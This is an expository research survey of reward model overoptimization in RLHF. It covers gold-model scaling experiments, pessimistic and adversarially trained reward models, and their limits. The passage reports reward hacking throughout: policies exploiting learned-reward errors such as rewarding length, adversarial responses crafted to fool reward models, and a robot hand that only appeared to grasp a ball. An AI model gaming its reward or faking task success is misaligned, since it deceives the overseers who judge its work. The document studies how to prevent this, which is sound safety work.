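Nobody can measure the true reward when the judges are people, because people supply only comparisons. Many experiments therefore replace the people with a large reward model, called the gold model, whose scores define the true reward. Researchers use these scores to label pairs of responses, fit a smaller reward model to the labels, and optimize a policy against the smaller model. They can then compute the true reward of every response the policy gives and see when that reward stops improving.

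### The first measurements of overoptimization

Overoptimization means that the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a gold model of 6 billion parameters and learned rewards from models of 3 million to 3 billion. They labelled 100,000 pairs, always in favor of the response with the higher gold score, and kept 10% for testing. They then optimized either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-k sampling, which draws k responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. (The usual name is best-of-n, but n here is the number of comparisons.)

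With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Let D be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score closely followed

- D(a − bD) for best-of-k sampling, and
- D(a − b ln D) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, for example, best-of-k sampling gains at most 0.9, at D = 3, and has lost the whole gain by D = 6. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-k formula from runs with k up to 1,000, then confirmed it with k up to 60,000.

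The fall in gold score requires errors in the learned reward that grow as the policy moves away from the training data. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors would only slow the rise in gold score. Suppose the learned reward is the gold score plus noise, where the gold score and the noise are independent and normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance. Selecting for learned reward then selects partly for noise, so each extra point of learned reward brings only 0.8 points of gold score.

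With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. Above that number, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, while one pass over four times as much data was substantially better.

A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only stopped the policy from moving further, much as ending training early would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also calculated, but did not test, the benefit of collecting fresh labels and fitting a new reward model several times during training. If a and b stay the same, four rounds would add bD ln 4 to the gain, or 0.69 for b = 0.1 and D = 5.

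### A law for the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the largest possible gain in true reward over the starting policy grows as

√min(ln n, K),

where K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that training allows.

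Their theoretical model treats the problem as picking from a list. Each response has its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution, and suits a given prompt with probability p. The learner sees n comparisons of pairs that someone chose without knowing the rewards, and then picks a response that suits the prompt. The starting policy picks without any information about rewards, so it earns the mean. In standard deviations of the true reward, no learner's expected gain can exceed

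√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pn))).

The data limit the gain because n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, of which about 2pn suit the prompt. Even a learner given all their rewards could only pick the best one, and the best of many normal draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. On average, it is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million.

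The divergence budget limits the gain because high rewards are rare under the starting policy, and a policy that concentrates on rare responses has a large KL divergence. For example, always picking the best of 100 random responses gives a divergence of about 3.6. At that divergence, the bound on the gain is 2.7, close to the actual gain of 2.5.

Aouad and colleagues show that a learner can reach this rate by using n comparisons to cover every pair among about √(2n) responses, or 774 responses for 300,000 comparisons. If the labels are always correct, the learner gets the complete ranking of these responses and can pick the best one that suits the prompt. For large n and K, the resulting gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound.

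If the labels contain Bradley-Terry noise, the learner ranks responses by the share of comparisons they won. When the noise scale equals the standard deviation of the rewards, the typical error for an average response among the 774 is about 0.08 standard deviations by a direct estimate. The proof uses a much looser limit on this error, which stays above one standard deviation until there are about 10³⁵ responses. For smaller datasets, the proof relies on a policy that follows a single comparison, so it guarantees only a small fraction of the possible gain.

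The model explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. Its learned reward is the average true reward given the data, so optimizing a policy harder against it never lowers the true reward.

### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues fitted reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them up, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. They made smaller datasets by using fewer prompts, down to two prompts with 600 comparisons in total. They then applied best-of-k sampling to 128 new prompts, with k up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any k.

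The table gives R², the share of the variation in this score that each formula explains, for four of the ten settings. The last row uses the best KL-penalized policy instead of best-of-k sampling. Aouad and colleagues approximated this policy by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, without training a language model.

| Reward model | Labels | √ln n | ln n | √n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
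| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all settings, the proposed law explains 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95% to 96% with noisy ones. The noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. Switching between the two optimization methods made almost no difference.

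The √ln n law fits much better than growth in proportion to n or √n, but ln n fits almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. None of these four formulas levels off. If the true curve were √ln n at the ten dataset sizes used, a curve that approaches a ceiling at the rate n^(−1/4) would still fit it with an R² of 0.97. So these data are not enough to distinguish slow growth without limit from slow saturation. In this experiment the scores must eventually saturate, because no method can do better than picking the best of the 8,192 responses.

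The experiment also chose k by the gold score, which a developer could not do. The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of comparing more responses to the same prompts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of pairs from 116,000 to 2.3 million on a fixed set of prompts. Above a million pairs, the reward model overfitted and the trained policies got worse.

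### Why the law is compatible with a 1/√n gap

Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100 million doubles ln n from 9.2 to 18.4, so the data-limited term √ln n grows by a factor of only 1.41. This is an extrapolation, because 100 million is more than 300 times the size of the largest dataset in the experiment. The factor also depends on p. If only one response in a thousand suits a given prompt (p = 0.001), the full term √ln(1 + 2pn) doubles over the same range.

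By contrast, the same increase in data shrinks the bound on the gap by a factor of a hundred in the theorems for fixed datasets. But those theorems bound the distance to the best policy for a fixed reward class and fixed coverage, while the scaling law describes the gain over the starting policy.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 candidate responses, and the best is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the learned policy falls 0.5 short of the best response with 10,000 comparisons, and this gap shrinks as 1/√n, the gap is 0.005 with 100 million. The gain over the starting policy then rises from 2.7 to 3.195, or by 18%. More comparisons of the same responses can't raise it above 3.2. Reaching 3.9 would take about 10,000 responses, and the learner would need comparisons that include the new ones.

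In Aouad and colleagues' model, comparisons of old responses give no information about the rewards of new ones, so the number of unknown rewards grows with the number of responses. In a linear class, by contrast, comparisons of a few responses can give information about all the others.

Aouad and colleagues also recommend increasing the divergence budget in step with ln(pn). A ten-thousandfold increase in data would then raise the recommended budget by only about 9.2 units of KL divergence.

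### Tests of pessimistic rewards

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested whether pessimism can replace the KL penalty. Their method, PET, first fits a reward model in the usual way. It then keeps training the reward model to lower the score of the best of 64 sampled responses, relative to the score of a reference policy, while still fitting the labels well.

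They trained billion-parameter models to summarize text. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a person. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained policy won, with the policy's KL divergence in brackets.

| Learned reward | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

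Without a penalty, training on the ordinary reward ruined the policy, and PET prevented this. But the ordinary reward with a penalty did almost as well as PET without one, so the main result is that pessimism can substitute for the penalty. Using both was worse than using either alone.

In best-of-k sampling, PET raised the win rate from 28.4% to 38.2% at k = 16, but only from 34.2% to 36.8% at k = 128. The ordinary reward's win rate was still rising with k over this range, so overoptimization had not yet set in.

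Xu and colleagues also trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Unlike in summarization, the true reward was known, because the model that supplied the labels also graded the results. PET scored 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for the ordinary reward with a KL penalty. The results table has no error bars.

PET also has a guarantee of order 1/√n, but it covers only best-of-k policies. The 40.8% and 98.3% come from reinforcement learning, which the guarantee does not cover. For rewards between −1 and 1, a coverage coefficient of 1, a log covering number of 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 3 million comparisons for a gap of 0.1.

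Ono and colleagues used a gold model to compare several remedies. AdvPO builds a confidence region from the reward model's last-layer features and trains on a pessimistic reward within it, much like the ellipsoid method for linear rewards. UWO averages several reward models and subtracts a penalty for their disagreement, while BSPO changes how the reward model is trained. Ono and colleagues' own method, SignCert-PO, identifies responses whose learned reward could cross the average after a small change in the reward model's last layer, then reduces their influence on training and can reverse it.

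The table gives the share of comparisons with a reference response that each policy won according to the gold model.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary reward | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| UWO | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
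| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

On the instruction task, training on the ordinary reward made the policy worse than no preference training. AdvPO's win rate was more than double the ordinary reward's for Pythia summaries but lower for Qwen2.5 summaries, so pessimism about the last layer does not reliably help. These win rates may be higher than developers could achieve, because Ono and colleagues used the gold model to choose each method's settings. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, because its gold score collapsed when the penalty weight was only 0.001.

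### Tests of adversarially trained rewards

Another remedy is to search for responses that fool the reward model and add them to its training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated this search in a method called Adv-RM:

1. Fit two reward models to the same comparisons with different random seeds.
2. Train an adversarial policy to write responses that the first model scores above the starting policy's average and the second scores as low as possible.
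3. Keep the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, and pair each with an ordinary response that the first model scores above average.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the data, with the ordinary response marked as better, and fit a new reward model.

Two rounds were enough to stop the attack. The method needs no new human labels, but it can miss a bad response that both models score too highly.

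With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned rewards from 8-billion-parameter models, the attack succeeded on all 128 test prompts before adversarial training. A response counted as a success if its learned reward was above average and its gold score was in roughly the bottom 5% of the starting policy's responses. Training a policy for too long on the learned reward produced such responses only 1.3% of the time.

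Adversarial training made the policy's gold score much more stable, but its highest gold score rose only slightly. A developer who knew when to stop training would therefore gain little, but that is hard to know without a gold model, so the extra stability is useful. In a second experiment with human preference data, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Adversarial training triples the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

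Bukharin and colleagues also found a possible reason why methods like UWO can underperform. Disagreement between reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score on the starting policy's responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation on adversarial responses (−0.70). A penalty for disagreement therefore mostly adds noise until the policy has moved far from its starting point.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, instead trained reward models on several fixed kinds of altered text. They changed characters and words, swapped tokens to raise the score, shifted the model's internal representations of tokens, and inserted unrelated sentences. For the text edits, they penalized the reward model whenever an altered response scored higher than the original.

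In a test on a 3-billion-parameter reward model, an attacker had up to 512 steps to edit a worse response until it outscored the better one. The training cut the success rate of simple character and word edits from 93.3% to 62.7%. Swaps of plausible words still succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%, although they took more steps.

Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies, and a language model judged them on 1,774 prompts. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the policy trained on the more robust reward won 46.3% of comparisons with the policy trained on the ordinary reward and lost 42.6%. With a weight of 0.02, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. These differences are small but statistically significant, and the policies trained on the more robust reward also stayed closer to the starting model. A more strongly trained reward model fitted held-out labels less well than the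 ordinary one but produced better policies, so test results were a poor guide to policy quality, as in the earlier examples of ranking accuracy.

### What a gold model cannot show about people

A gold-model experiment measures how far the learned reward departs from the source of the labels, but not how far that source departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The human labelers preferred this behavior, so a reward model that fitted their labels perfectly would have rewarded it too.

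The design also guarantees conditions that people may violate. A single fixed function produces every label, which rules out cyclic preferences like those in the first section. When Aouad and colleagues added noise, they drew it from the Bradley-Terry model itself, so their noisy results do not cover tired or biased labellers, or groups of people who want different things.

The gold models also have flaws. Bukharin and colleagues also attacked Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, the gold model in their experiment, and found that it can give high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle. Human judges confirmed that 83% of the attacks on this model had succeeded. A gold-model experiment would assign such answers a high true reward, so a policy that learned to write them would appear to be improving.

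Using a language model as the judge instead of the gold model does not solve the problem. A judge with 405 billion parameters confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the same reward model, although an attack counted only if the judge preferred the same response regardless of the order in which the two were shown.
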